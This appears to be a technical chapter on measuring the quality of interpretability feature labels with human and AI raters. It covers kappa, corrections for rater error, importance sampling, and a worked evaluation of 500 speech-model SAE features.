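When several people judge the same items, researchers usually report how well they agree. Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. But if nearly all labels are good, two raters who approve everything without listening will agree every time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let p_o be the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected if each rater gave the same proportion of each answer as before, but at random. Then

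$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Suppose two raters answer the question "Is this label wrong?" for 100 labels. Each says yes to 5% of them, and they agree on 92%. By chance, they would both say yes 0.05 × 0.05 of the time and both say no 0.95 × 0.95 of the time, so

$$p_e = 0.0025 + 0.9025 = 0.905, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.92 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx 0.16$$

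The full set of answers shows why kappa is so low.

| | Rater B: yes | Rater B: no |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rater A: yes | 1 | 4 |
| Rater A: no | 4 | 91 |

Between them, the raters flagged nine labels as wrong, but they agreed on only one. The 92% agreement is therefore of little help in finding the bad labels. If each rater had said yes half the time, the same raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84.

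Real ratings of specialist images show a similar gap. In *PathoGaze1.0* (2025), ten participants diagnosed 60 slides of lymph node tissue. Pairs of participants agreed 75.7% of the time, but the average kappa was 0.555. Agreement was lower on harder slides. Kappa was 0.770 for normal slides and slides with large tumors, but 0.382 for normal slides and slides with tiny ones. When participants saw some of the slides again, they changed their diagnosis in 13 of 70 cases (19%).

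A study of labels can measure how consistent each rater is by repeating a few items, which takes little extra work. If raters often contradict themselves, disagreement between raters is weak evidence against a label.

Agreement between raters doesn't show that they are right. Two listeners who both mistake breath noise for rain could have a kappa of 1, just as an AI labeler and scorer can share a mistake. Raters can also agree about something that isn't there, as Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators did when they found patterns in sentences picked by random directions. If a label is very broad, all the raters will agree that it fits.

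Only a task with known answers can separate agreement from accuracy. In Paulo and Belrose's odd-one-out test, the researchers knew which passage was the intruder, so they could calculate how often each person was right about each feature. On 40 text features, two people's scores had a correlation of 0.87. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's. An AI judge can therefore appear to match human judgment more or less closely depending on which person a study uses, at least with only three to five trials per feature.

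### Specialist raters

Doctors are the obvious raters for medical data. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on models that predict outcomes such as death in hospital from 48 hours of intensive care records. An AI model labeled the features, and four clinicians rated 30 of the labels. Mean ratings were high, between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5, but agreement among the clinicians was much weaker. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that treats a 4 and a 5 as closer than a 1 and a 5, ranged from 0.11 to 0.47.

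These results are compatible because, if nearly all ratings are 4 or 5, agreement by chance is high and kappa can be low even when raters often agree. The clinicians found most labels plausible but often differed on which were better or worse. The averages are therefore useful evidence about the labels as a group, but one clinician's low rating is weak evidence against a particular label.

The typical mistake was to name a specific cause when others fit the data just as well. A feature might be labelled "septic shock" when the records show only low blood pressure and a fast pulse. A layperson would probably accept the label because it sounds expert. Even a doctor may accept it if asked only to rate whether it is plausible, because septic shock could produce those readings. It would be better to ask which other conditions could produce them.

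Experts can also use a label to predict when a feature will be active, and these predictions can be scored as right or wrong. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read descriptions of features from a medical search model and judged whether each feature would be active on a text passage. Their averaged answers were correct for 27 of 30 passages. In all three errors, the feature was active but the experts had judged it inactive, so some of the descriptions may have been too narrow.

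Thirty passages give only a rough estimate of accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval of about 73% to 98%. The team also drew the 30 features from the 60 with the highest automatic scores, so the result describes the best features, as with the audio names that experts rated 4.29. The result only partly supports the automatic score, because a full test would include low-scoring features and check that experts did worse on them.

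Experts disagree about how to identify some concepts. *Automated Detection of Cribriform Growth Patterns in Prostate Histology Images* (2020) asked 23 pathologists to identify a sieve-like pattern of prostate cancer growth. The average kappa between pairs of pathologists was 0.62. For 19 of the 30 cribriform cases, fewer than 60% of the pathologists agreed on the label. If a feature responded to exactly these cases, a panel of three pathologists could easily reject the correct label.

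Zafeiriou and colleagues avoided part of this problem by naming features from outlines that pathologists had already drawn. Three pathologists marked each sample, and the team trained its system to predict the fraction who had marked each spot, which preserves their disagreement better than a majority vote. The team left three of the nine patterns out of later tests because there were too few places where at least two pathologists had marked them.

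The named features also worked on new data. They detected cribriform glands in samples from another hospital with an AUROC of 0.849. For the most severe growth pattern, AUROC ranged from 0.846 to 0.919 on unseen samples judged by up to six pathologists. Outlines take a lot of expert time, but researchers can reuse them for every later SAE, whereas a rating of a finished label is useful only for that label. However, this method can name only patterns that the pathologists were looking for.

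In many medical studies, no expert checks the labels. *MedSAE* (2025), a study of a chest X-ray model, tested its labels only with an AI scorer and a control with shuffled labels, and calls for validation by medical experts.

### Matching the task to the difficulty

The best task depends on why the evidence is hard to check. The table compares six tasks, including the one where people mark a feature's location.

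| Task | Right answer known? | Most useful when | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rate a label | No | Raters are scarce and bad labels are obvious | Favors broad labels |
| Describe the clips, then compare with the label | No | Raters know the vocabulary | Descriptions are hard to write and to score |
| Choose between labels | Yes | Clips are slow to play | Result depends on the alternatives |
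| Choose between clips, given a label | Yes | The label may be too broad | Needs more listening |
| Sort clips without a label | Yes | The shared quality has no name | Doesn't test the label |
| Mark where the feature is active | Yes | A short sound sits in a long clip | Needs exact activation times |

Rating a label is quick, but it can lead people to look for reasons to agree. Someone who has just read "rain" may hear rain in breath noise. Asking raters to finish a description before they see the label avoids this. Experts can describe familiar material, but Wu and colleagues' failed trial suggests that crowd workers often can't, and even an expert may have no standard term for a shimmering metallic texture. Researchers then have to decide whether "jingling" and "metallic shimmer" mean the same thing.

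Asking people to choose between labels works well when the evidence takes a long time to review, because a listener can test several labels while hearing a set of clips once. Like contrast clips, the alternative labels should come from similar features, such as "house" and "drum and bass" for hardstyle tracks. People should also be able to answer "none of these", or they will have to pick a label even when all of them are wrong. When the raters are experts, the alternatives can include other diagnoses that fit the same readings, to catch overly specific labels like those Yeo and colleagues found.

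Asking people to choose between clips tests more directly whether a label predicts a feature's activity. *SAEExplainer* (2026) did this with text, giving people a label and asking which of two texts activated the feature. The other text was similar in meaning but didn't activate the feature at all, so a broad label would fit both and wouldn't help people choose. The researchers also hid which method had written each label. An audio version needs only two short clips per trial, and listeners can replay them. In a related test, Diwan and colleagues had crowd workers match labels to speech clips.

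Sorting suits sounds that people recognize but can't name. In an audio version of Paulo and Belrose's odd-one-out test, the listener would have to remember five clips at once, so each clip should last a second or two at most.

Singh and colleagues tested steering with another task without words. Ten people heard a clip representing a feature and three versions of a generated melody. One version was unchanged, one had the feature turned up, and one had a random direction turned up by the same amount. They picked the version with the feature turned up as the best match in 66 of 100 trials, twice the rate expected from guessing. The features came from the 50 that CLAP ranked as easiest to steer, so the result doesn't extend to typical features. It also doesn't test labels, since listeners compared sounds only with other sounds.

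Asking listeners to mark when a sound occurs could settle cases such as "snare drum" versus "rock music". Colin and colleagues' participants clicked on an image; similarly, a listener could press a key whenever they hear the sound the label names. If the label is "snare drum" and the key presses line up with the feature's activity, the label fits those moments as well as the clip as a whole. Reaction times vary by much more than the 20 or 40 milliseconds of an audio token, so this works for widely spaced drum hits but not for neighboring consonants. For those, listeners would need to mark a point on a recording they can slow down and replay.

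## Estimating label quality from raters who make mistakes

Researchers can't tell from a single judgment whether a label is bad or the rater made a mistake, but if they know how often raters make mistakes, they can correct for them over many judgments. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) did this for labels of neurons in image models, using Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who were wrong almost a quarter of the time.

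### Beyond the strongest examples

In the usual crowd study, raters see a feature's strongest examples and say whether the label fits each one. This measures only recall, so a label can fit any number of other inputs without lowering its score. A label can also score well when it is too narrow and fits the strongest examples but not the moderate ones, like the label about protection for a feature that also responded to "Buffy".

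The team instead estimated the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the concept named in its label, over all 50,000 images in a standard ImageNet collection. Correlation had been one of the few scores to pass both sanity checks in the earlier work by Oikarinen and colleagues, and a simple case shows why. Suppose a feature is either on or off and is active on a small share p of inputs. If the label fits all of those inputs but k times as many in total, the correlation is

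$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1 - kp}{k(1 - p)}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

A label that is twice as broad as it should be has a correlation of 0.71, and one that is ten times as broad has a correlation of 0.32. If the label is too narrow and fits only a share s of the active inputs, the correlation is about √s, so a label that fits half of them also gets 0.71. These values stay about the same however rare the feature is.

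The drawback is that this method needs many ratings. The team paid about $0.004 per rating, including fees, so rating each of 50,000 images three times would cost about $600 for a single label. At about one second each, those 150,000 ratings would take about 42 hours.

### What rater errors do to a rare concept

The team estimated the rater error rate on Mechanical Turk at about 23%. This does little harm when a concept is present in half of the images, but a great deal when it is rare. Suppose a concept appears in 50 of the 50,000 images. One rater who looks at all of them will correctly mark 50 × 0.77, or about 38. The same rater will wrongly mark 49,950 × 0.23, or about 11,500. Majority votes help less than one might expect:

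| Ratings per image | True marks | False marks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 38 | 11,500 |
| Three, majority vote | 43 | 6,700 |
| Nine, majority vote | 48 | 1,750 |

The effect on the correlation can also be calculated. Let π be the share of images with the concept, e the rater error rate, and μ the share of images a rater marks. If raters' errors are unrelated to the neuron's activation, the correlation measured from single ratings is

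$$r_{\text{measured}} = r \,(1 - 2e)\sqrt{\frac{\pi(1 - \pi)}{\mu(1 - \mu)}}, \qquad \mu = \pi(1 - e) + (1 - \pi)e$$

With π = 0.001 and e = 0.23, a perfect label has a measured correlation of 0.04 instead of 1. A label four times too broad has π = 0.004 and a true correlation of 0.50, but its measured correlation is also 0.04. Nearly all the marks are false under either label, so the score hardly depends on how broad the label is. Correlation therefore loses its main advantage over recall when the errors are not corrected.

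### Importance sampling

The first of the team's two techniques reduces the number of images that raters have to see. Correlation is an average over all N images, where ã and c̃ are the activation and the presence of the concept after subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation:

$$r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde{a}_i\,\tilde{c}_i$$

For a concept present in one image in 1,000, c̃ is about 32 for an image that shows it and −0.03 for one that does not. A few images therefore determine most of the result. A random sample of 180 images would have an 84% chance of containing none of the 50 images that show the concept.

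Importance sampling draws the influential images more often and then gives each of them less weight. The ideal chance of drawing an image is proportional to the size of its term, |ã c̃|, but nobody knows c̃ before the raters have answered. The team therefore used SigLIP, a model that links images and text, to guess whether the concept is present. They combined the guided sampling with ordinary random sampling, in which every image has the same chance p(x) = 1/N:

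$$q(x) = 0.8\,q_{\text{SigLIP}}(x) + 0.2\,p(x), \qquad \text{weight} = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Suppose SigLIP flags 100 images, including 45 of the 50 that show the concept, and the guided part draws evenly from those 100. A sample of 180 will then contain about 144 flagged images and 36 others, and about 65 of the 180 will show the concept. Each flagged image has a weight of 0.0025, and each of the others has a weight of 5. If the raters make no mistakes, the concept's frequency estimated from the flagged images is 65 × 0.0025 / 180, or 0.0009, close to the true 0.0010.

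The missing 0.0001 comes from the five images that SigLIP missed. Fewer than one sample in 200 will contain any of them, but one that does will give an estimate of almost 0.03. The estimate is therefore correct on average, but it is slightly too low in a typical sample and far too high in a rare one. The random part of the sampling at least makes it possible to draw missed images, and it keeps every weight at or below 5.

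How much the method helps depends on how well SigLIP recognizes the concept. In a simulation without rater errors, the team compared the two kinds of sampling for 2,048 neurons, with 180 images per neuron. The table shows the average relative error of the estimated correlation.

| SigLIP's AUROC for the concept | Neurons | Random sampling | Guided sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.6 | 217 | 0.271 | 0.268 |
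| 0.6–0.8 | 209 | 0.408 | 0.351 |
| 0.8–0.95 | 204 | 0.447 | 0.299 |
| 0.95–0.99 | 359 | 0.513 | 0.210 |
| Above 0.99 | 1,059 | 0.677 | 0.089 |

For more than half of the neurons, SigLIP recognized the concept almost perfectly, and guided sampling reduced the error more than sevenfold. For the neurons whose concepts SigLIP recognized worst, guided sampling made almost no difference. Labels for sounds and tissue would probably fall in these upper rows of the table more often. For example, CLAP represents each clip with a single vector, so it can hardly find the clips with a particular consonant.

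Researchers without a good guide can sample images according to activation alone. This also beat random sampling by a wide margin, though not by as much as the guided version. The best variant sampled each image with probability proportional to ã². It needs no second model, so it is a sensible starting point for proteins or unusual sounds.

Importance sampling doesn't correct rater errors. In the example with 180 images, raters with a 23% error rate would wrongly mark about eight of the 36 unflagged images as containing the concept. Each of these images has a weight of 5, so the estimated frequency of the concept would be about 0.23, more than 200 times too high.

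### Combining the votes

The second technique replaces majority voting with a probability. Suppose k of m raters say that the concept is present. Let β be the prior, the probability that the concept is present before anyone votes. By Bayes' rule, the probability after the votes is

$$P = \frac{\beta(1-e)^k e^{m-k}}{\beta(1-e)^k e^{m-k} + (1-\beta)\,e^k(1-e)^{m-k}}$$

The same rule is easier to use in terms of odds:

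$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\left(\frac{1-e}{e}\right)^{\text{yes votes} - \text{no votes}}$$

With an error rate of 23%, each yes vote multiplies the odds by 0.77/0.23, or 3.35, and each no vote divides them by the same number. Two yes votes multiply the odds by 11.2. If the prior is 0.01, two yes votes raise the odds from 1:99 to about 1:9, a probability of 0.10. If the prior is 0.5, they raise the probability to 0.92.

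| Votes | Prior 0.01 | Prior 0.05 | Prior 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two of two yes | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.92 |
| Three of three yes | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| Two of three yes | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| One of three yes | 0.003 | 0.02 | 0.23 |

A majority vote would count the concept as present whenever two of three raters said yes, even when the probability that it is present is 3%. The team used the probabilities to calculate the correlation instead, so doubtful images have little effect on it.

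They tried two kinds of prior. The simpler one was 0.05 for every image, and other values between 0.02 and 0.2 worked about as well. According to the team, this is because changing the prior mostly rescales all the probabilities, and rescaling does not change a correlation. The other prior came from SigLIP and varied by image, so a single yes vote could settle a case that was already likely under that prior.

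According to the team, sampling reduced the number of images needed about 13-fold, and the new way of combining votes reduced the ratings per image about threefold. Together they cut the cost of checking 1,000 labels about 40-fold, from roughly $90,000 to $2,160. An earlier preprint reported the two reductions as about 30-fold and fivefold.

In a trial with real workers, combining the two techniques worked clearly better than using either alone. The trial covered ten neurons, with 600 images per neuron and nine raters per image, and used ImageNet's class labels as the correct answers. Judging by this trial, correlation estimates from a study with 180 images and three raters per label would be off by about 25% with the simple prior and 20% with the SigLIP prior.

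A study of 1,000 labels at this size takes 540,000 judgments. Image raters work fast, so at one second per judgment the study takes 150 hours. With ten-second sound clips, it would take 1,500 hours and cost about $21,600 at the same hourly pay.

### Comparing five labeling methods

In the main study in *Beyond Top Activations*, workers checked labels from five methods for each of 100 random neurons from two image models, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16 (200 neurons in total). Linear Explanations chooses concepts that predict activation over its whole range, and the study limited it to one concept per neuron. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT are older and simpler. DnD and MAIA use large language models to write free-form descriptions. The table shows the average correlations.

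| Method | ResNet-50, simple prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B-16, simple prior | ViT-B-16, SigLIP prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| DnD | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

Linear Explanations ranked first in every column. The two language-model methods did no better than the simpler ones. The team says this is because they concentrate on the strongest examples, which leads to overly specific labels, and because their descriptions vary more in quality. MAIA sometimes produced the best description of a neuron, such as "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature", but it also produced "Undetermined Selectivity".

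All the averages are low, partly because many ResNet-50 neurons respond to several unrelated things, such as trains and invertebrates. Remaining rater errors also lower the measured correlations. A few ViT-B-16 neurons scored above 0.5, including one that seems to respond only to ibexes and mountain goats.

The result tables changed between the preprint and the published paper. The preprint used 90 images and two raters per label, which was half as many images and a third as many judgments as in the published paper. Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect ranked first and second on average in both versions, but the order of the other three methods changed. The differences among those three are therefore too small to rely on.

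The lead of Linear Explanations also depends on the prior. Its advantage over CLIP-Dissect was statistically significant for both models with the SigLIP prior, but for neither with the simple prior (p = 0.06 and p = 0.43). However, the tested version of Linear Explanations also uses SigLIP to find its labels. If SigLIP confuses two kinds of bird, the method may choose the wrong name, and the prior will then make that name look right. The labeler and the scorer shared an error in the same way when both mistook breath noise for rain.

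It isn't clear how much of the lead comes from this. A better prior removes noise, which should raise the scores of good labels most. The SigLIP prior also more than doubled MAIA's score on ViT-B-16, even though GPT-4o wrote MAIA's labels. Repeating the analysis with SigLIP 2 gave similar results, but SigLIP 2 is SigLIP's successor and may well have the same weaknesses.

The team also ran a test without raters or a prior. They used the labels to find neurons that could recognize classes from other image collections, and measured how well those neurons did. Linear Explanations had the highest average AUROC on all three collections, beating CLIP-Dissect by 0.024, 0.019 and 0.001. Overall, it is probably the best of the five methods, but by less than the columns with the SigLIP prior suggest.

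### When the prior is wrong

For ImageNet classes, a SigLIP prior is a reasonable choice. In the trial, SigLIP without any human ratings was as accurate as 800 human judgments per label with the simple prior. The team therefore recommends using SigLIP alone below about 100 judgments per label, combining it with human ratings between 100 and 1,000, and using the simple prior with human ratings above 1,000.

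These thresholds don't apply to evidence that the model recognizes poorly. Suppose an audio model gives a probability of 0.95 that a clip contains rain, but the clip actually contains breath noise. With a rater error rate of 23%, the probability only falls to 0.85 if two of three listeners say there is no rain, and it is still 0.34 if all three do. All three will say no only 46% of the time, so the model's mistake goes uncorrected in more than half of such clips.

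Votes from more listeners would eventually outweigh the model's prior, but collecting them is slow, since a thousand judgments of ten-second clips take 2.8 hours per label. A quicker precaution is to analyze the same votes under both priors. If a label scores well only with the model's prior, the raters have not confirmed it.

### When raters make the same mistakes

The formula for combining votes assumes that errors are independent and equally likely for every image, but the trial data don't fit this assumption. Independent errors at a rate of 23% would allow a kappa of at most (1 − 2 × 0.23)², or 0.29, but the raters' kappa was 0.395, probably because some images misled many of them at once. Mistakes in the ImageNet labels would also make agreement higher than the error rate predicts, since all the raters who noticed one would be counted as wrong.

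The team also tried giving each pair of image and concept its own error rate. In the distribution they fitted to the ratings, the average error rate is again about 23%, but roughly one pair in eight has a rate above 50%. Adding raters makes the majority vote more likely to be wrong for these pairs. This more realistic model gave slightly less accurate correlations than the simple one, possibly because even nine ratings are too few to estimate an error rate for each pair.

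*Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms*, a 2014 paper on estimating workers' error rates, makes the same assumption of independence, and *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014) acknowledges that differences in difficulty violate it. Its method needs no correct answers. Two workers i and j agree on a yes-or-no question only if both are right or both are wrong. If they agree on a share A of the questions, then

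$$2A_{ij} - 1 = (1 - 2e_i)(1 - 2e_j)$$

Three workers give three such equations, enough to find all three error rates. If the rates are equal and each pair agrees 80% of the time, each worker is wrong about 11% of the time. The method still worked well on real data where tasks varied in difficulty. But if all listeners mistake breath noise for rain in the same 20% of clips and are otherwise right, the method estimates their error rate as zero.

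Raters also make errors because they lack knowledge, and the team warns that its crowd may favor simple labels over ones that require expertise. Suppose workers can only guess whether tissue images show cribriform glands. Their true error rate is 50%, so their votes should leave the odds unchanged. But if the researchers use the 23% error rate they measured on everyday objects, three guesses that happen to favor a label will multiply its odds by 37. The error rate therefore needs to be measured separately for each kind of label.

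Estimating a separate error rate for each rater doesn't solve this either. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) analyzes two groups of workers, each expert on one type of item and ignorant of the other. The Dawid–Skene model, a standard way of combining votes, assigns each worker one fixed pattern of errors, so in this case its accuracy can't improve as fast as it otherwise does. A panel of birdwatchers and musicians would have the same problem if researchers used one error rate per person for both birdsong and drums.

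### Measuring errors with known-answer clips

A simpler calculation is enough if researchers only want to know how often a label fits the clips they tested. Let q be the true share of clips that the label fits and e the rater error rate. A rater says "yes" either correctly, to a clip that fits, or by mistake, to one that doesn't:

$$\text{observed agreement} = q(1-e) + (1-q)e, \qquad q = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - e}{1 - 2e}$$

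If raters err 23% of the time and agree with a label on 70% of clips, the label fits about 87% of them. Such raters can't agree with any label more than 77% of the time, except by chance. If observed agreement is clearly higher, the error rate is wrong or the errors don't follow the assumed error model.

To estimate e, researchers mix in clips whose answers they already know. For the label "rain", they could take recordings of speech and add rain to half of them. The raters shouldn't be able to tell these clips from the real ones, so the length, editing and loudness should match. The share of wrong answers on the known clips is the estimate of e.

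A few dozen judgments with known answers aren't enough to estimate the raters' error rate precisely. With 100 judgments, an observed error rate of 23% has a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 31%. In the example with 70% agreement, the true fit could therefore be from 78% to 100%. With 1,000 judgments, the range narrows to 84–91%. The judgments should cover many different clips, because a hundred answers about one difficult clip mostly reflect the error rate on that clip.

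The correction also becomes less stable as raters get worse. Each percentage point of uncertainty in the observed agreement becomes 1.9 points in the corrected estimate when the error rate is 23%, and five points when it is 40%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes the same problem with AI judges that are barely better than guessing. When raters are that weak, training them better or making the task easier will help more than applying the correction.

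A single error rate is often too simple for sound labels because listeners miss sounds much more often than they report ones that aren't there. *Crowdsourcing strong labels for sound event detection* (2021) compared crowd workers' tags with the known contents of audio mixtures. When a majority of workers reported a sound, it was there 98% of the time, but the majority found only 52% of the sounds present. Counting a sound as present if any worker reported it raised the share found to 89%, but only 70% of the resulting labels were correct.

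Misses and false alarms therefore need separate rates. If raters recognize a fitting clip with probability q₁ and reject an unsuitable one with probability q₀, the corrected estimate is

$$q = \frac{\text{observed agreement} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, introduced in 1978. It simplifies to the formula above when the two kinds of error are equally common. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the estimator for AI judges.

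The simple formula can badly underestimate how often a label fits when most of the listeners' errors are missed sounds. Suppose listeners recognize 52% of fitting clips and reject 99% of the others, and a label truly fits 80% of its clips. They will say yes to 41.8% of those clips. Their overall error rate, measured on clips with known answers, half of them fitting, is 24.5%. With that rate, the simple formula estimates that the label fits only 34% of its clips. Using separate error rates for fitting and non-fitting clips gives the correct 80%.

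Using separate error rates also changes how much each vote should count. For these listeners, a yes vote multiplies the odds by 52 (0.52/0.01), while a no vote only roughly halves them. One yes vote can therefore be stronger evidence than two no votes when the sound is faint. With a prior of 0.05, one yes and two no votes give a probability of 0.39, whereas the symmetric formula with a 23% error rate gives 0.02.

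Researchers must also choose how many of the known clips contain the sound. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes adjusting the split to make the final estimate as precise as possible. If a label fits 80% of clips, an error in estimating q₁ shifts the final estimate four times as much as an equal error in estimating q₀, so most of the known clips should contain the sound.

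Known answers can also be used to identify careless workers. In the sound-tagging study, a statistical model estimated each worker's competence from the votes. By its estimates, 33 of 680 workers had answered at random and 247 were highly competent. Using those estimates to combine the votes raised the share of sounds found from 52% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision. *What is the ground truth?* (2021) also weighted audio annotators by competence and found the resulting tags plausible, but only a comparison with known contents can show whether they are right.

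The hardest problem is that error rates on the known clips may not apply to the real ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had to assume that error rates carried over in a study of scientific reviews. An AI judge decided whether pairs of review comments were similar, and the researchers measured its error rates on 164 pairs, then used them to correct the results for 65,704. None of the 164 pairs had two human-written comments, so the researchers call their assumption "plausible but untested" for such pairs. Studies that use sound clips have a similar problem. Rain added to a clean recording is easier to recognize than a faint hiss that activates a feature, so error rates from the easy clips will be too low for the real ones and will make labels look worse than they are.

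Alternatively, careful experts can judge a random subset of the real clips. The estimator PPI++, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also covers, combines their judgments with the crowd's judgments of all the clips. In its simplest form, it adds the average difference between experts and crowd on the subset to the crowd's overall result. Suppose the crowd accepts a label for 60% of all clips and for 58% of the clips in the subset, where experts accept it for 75%. The estimate is then 60 + (75 − 58), or 77%. Unlike known-answer clips, the experts' answers can't be reused for other features. The method also needs experts who can recognize the property, and for a sound with no agreed name there may be none.

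## A complete check worked through: 500 features of a speech model

Diwan and colleagues combined most of the steps described so far, from choosing clips to paying listeners, in their study of the speech generator Qwen3-TTS. Given a few seconds of someone's speech, Qwen3-TTS reads out new text in the same voice.

### From activity to labels

The team trained an SAE with 4,096 features on layer 19 of the model's 28 layers. They then ran it on 218,400 held-out utterances and recorded each feature's maximum activity in each utterance. They counted an utterance as activating for a feature if this maximum was more than two standard deviations above the feature's average across the utterances where it was active. For contrast, they used utterances in which the feature was never active.

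A feature needed at least 20 utterances of each kind to be eligible, and 3,583 features qualified. The team drew 500 of these at random. For each one, Gemini 3.5 Flash received five activating and five contrast clips and described how the two groups differed. In the prompt, the team first told Gemini to listen without assuming any category, then gave it a checklist that included voice quality, recording conditions, pacing and emotional tone. One of the resulting labels was "Whispered or highly breathy, hushed speech".

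This procedure favors qualities that last through a whole clip. The model uses about 12 tokens per second, so the average utterance, which lasts about eight seconds, is roughly 100 tokens long. If a feature responds to a single consonant, that sound may fill only 1% of the clip, and Gemini's prompt did not indicate where it occurs.

### Three tests

Gemini also ran the three tests. The last column gives the chance that a judge answering at random would pass a feature, calculated from the test's design.

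| Test | Gemini's task | Guessing level | Pass mark | Chance of passing by guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coherence | Find the one contrast clip among ten activating clips, five times | 0.09 | 3 of 5 | 0.7% |
| Label fit | Decide whether each of 20 new clips, half of them activating, matches the label | 0.50 | 15 of 20 | 2.1% |
| Label stability | Compare the label with two newly written ones | 0.375 | 0.5 | 50% |

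For the stability test, Gemini labeled the feature two more times, once from the original ten clips and once from ten new ones. It then scored each new label 1 if it meant the same as the original label, 0.5 if it overlapped, and 0 if it was different or the case was unclear. The pass mark applies to the average of the two scores.

This is the weakest of the three tests because it averages the scores from the original and new clips. A feature passes with an average of exactly 0.5 if the original clips lead to the same label again and the new clips lead to a completely different one. Only the new clips test whether a label depends on which clips were drawn, so requiring 0.5 on those alone would have been a better rule. The features that passed all three tests averaged 0.849 with the original clips and 0.662 with new ones.

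Diwan and colleagues call a feature "automatically validated" if it passes all three tests. If the judge guessed every answer, fewer than one feature in 10,000 would pass.

### Results against controls

For comparison, the team ran the same tests on 500 random directions and 500 principal components. Principal components are the directions along which a model's activity varies most.

| Source of features | Coherence | Label fit | Label stability | Passed all three |
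| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAE | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 92 of 500 |
| Random directions | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 17 of 500 |
| Principal components | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 1 of 500 |
| SAE, shuffled labels | – | 0.50 | – | – |
| SAE, random clips | 0.10 | 0.50 | – | – |

The last two rows show that the scores depend on the right label and the right clips. With another feature's label, or with randomly chosen clips, Gemini did no better than guessing.

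On label fit, random directions beat guessing by about three-quarters as much as the SAE's features did. On coherence, they beat it by about half as much, and they passed all three tests less than a fifth as often. Testing label fit alone would have hidden most of this difference. The same may have happened in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, which found that partly random SAEs nearly matched trained ones on a similar test but didn't include an odd-one-out test.

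The two tests differ because a label can be true of many clips without describing what distinguishes them from other clips. If most of a direction's activating clips have male speakers, the label "male voice" will score above chance on label fit. But if the intruder clip also has a male speaker, the odd-one-out test is hard unless the ten activating clips have something else in common.

Label fit may also be low because Gemini judged each clip alone, whereas in the coherence test it could compare clips side by side. Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026), in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, tested how audio models judge spoken replies and found that a model's success on side-by-side contrasts often overstates its reliability without them. A label that correctly describes the difference between two groups may therefore still get a mediocre score.

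Lucky guessing would produce far fewer than the 17 random directions that passed, so the clips for each one probably share something audible, even though nothing in the model's training singled out these directions. If SAE features passed for the same reason equally often, that would account for 17 of the 92.

This comparison isn't quite fair, because the team treated SAE features and random directions differently. They used the maximum over an utterance for SAE features but the average for random directions, and a random direction's contrast clips only had to be at or below its mean. Features from an untrained SAE could have been treated the same way as the trained ones, but the team used untrained SAEs only elsewhere in the study, not in the labeling tests.

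### The human check

The team then hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge the labels of 100 of the original 500 features, 50 that had passed and 50 that had failed. For each feature, the workers decided whether the label matched each of ten clips, five activating and five contrast, and each clip got two or three ratings. They were right 64.4% of the time for features that had passed and 51.0% for those that had failed, compared with 50% for guessing.

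With 500 clips in each group, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The workers' answers therefore support Gemini's selection, and they don't come from the model that wrote and scored the labels. The 64.4% figure is much harder to interpret, because every feature that passed had scored at least 75% with Gemini. Either Gemini's scores were too high or the workers often misheard.

Suppose raters recognize a share h of the clips that match a label and wrongly accept a share f of those that don't. Let the true fit be the score that a listener who never erred would give. Since half of the clips are activating,

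$$\text{observed fit} - 0.5 = (\text{true fit} - 0.5)\,(h - f)$$

If both kinds of error are equally common, h − f is 1 − 2e, as in the error model of the previous section. Diwan and colleagues report neither an error rate nor how they combined the ratings of each clip, and both matter:

| Rater error rate | True fit if 64.4% is the average of single ratings | True fit if 64.4% comes from majority votes of three |
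| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 64% | 64% |
| 13% | 69% | 66% |
| 23% | 77% | 70% |
| 32% | 90% | 78% |

With single ratings, a listener error rate of 13% means the labels are mediocre and Gemini's scores of 75% or more were inflated by luck or by its own repeated mistakes. A rate of 32% means the labels are good and the listeners are unreliable.

The 13% comes from *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, the preprint of *Beyond Top Activations*. Nine workers judged each of 300 images for concepts the team chose because they were clear, such as "lizard". The published paper reported a rate of 23%. "Gravelly male narrator" is surely harder to judge than "lizard", so 13% is probably too low for voices.

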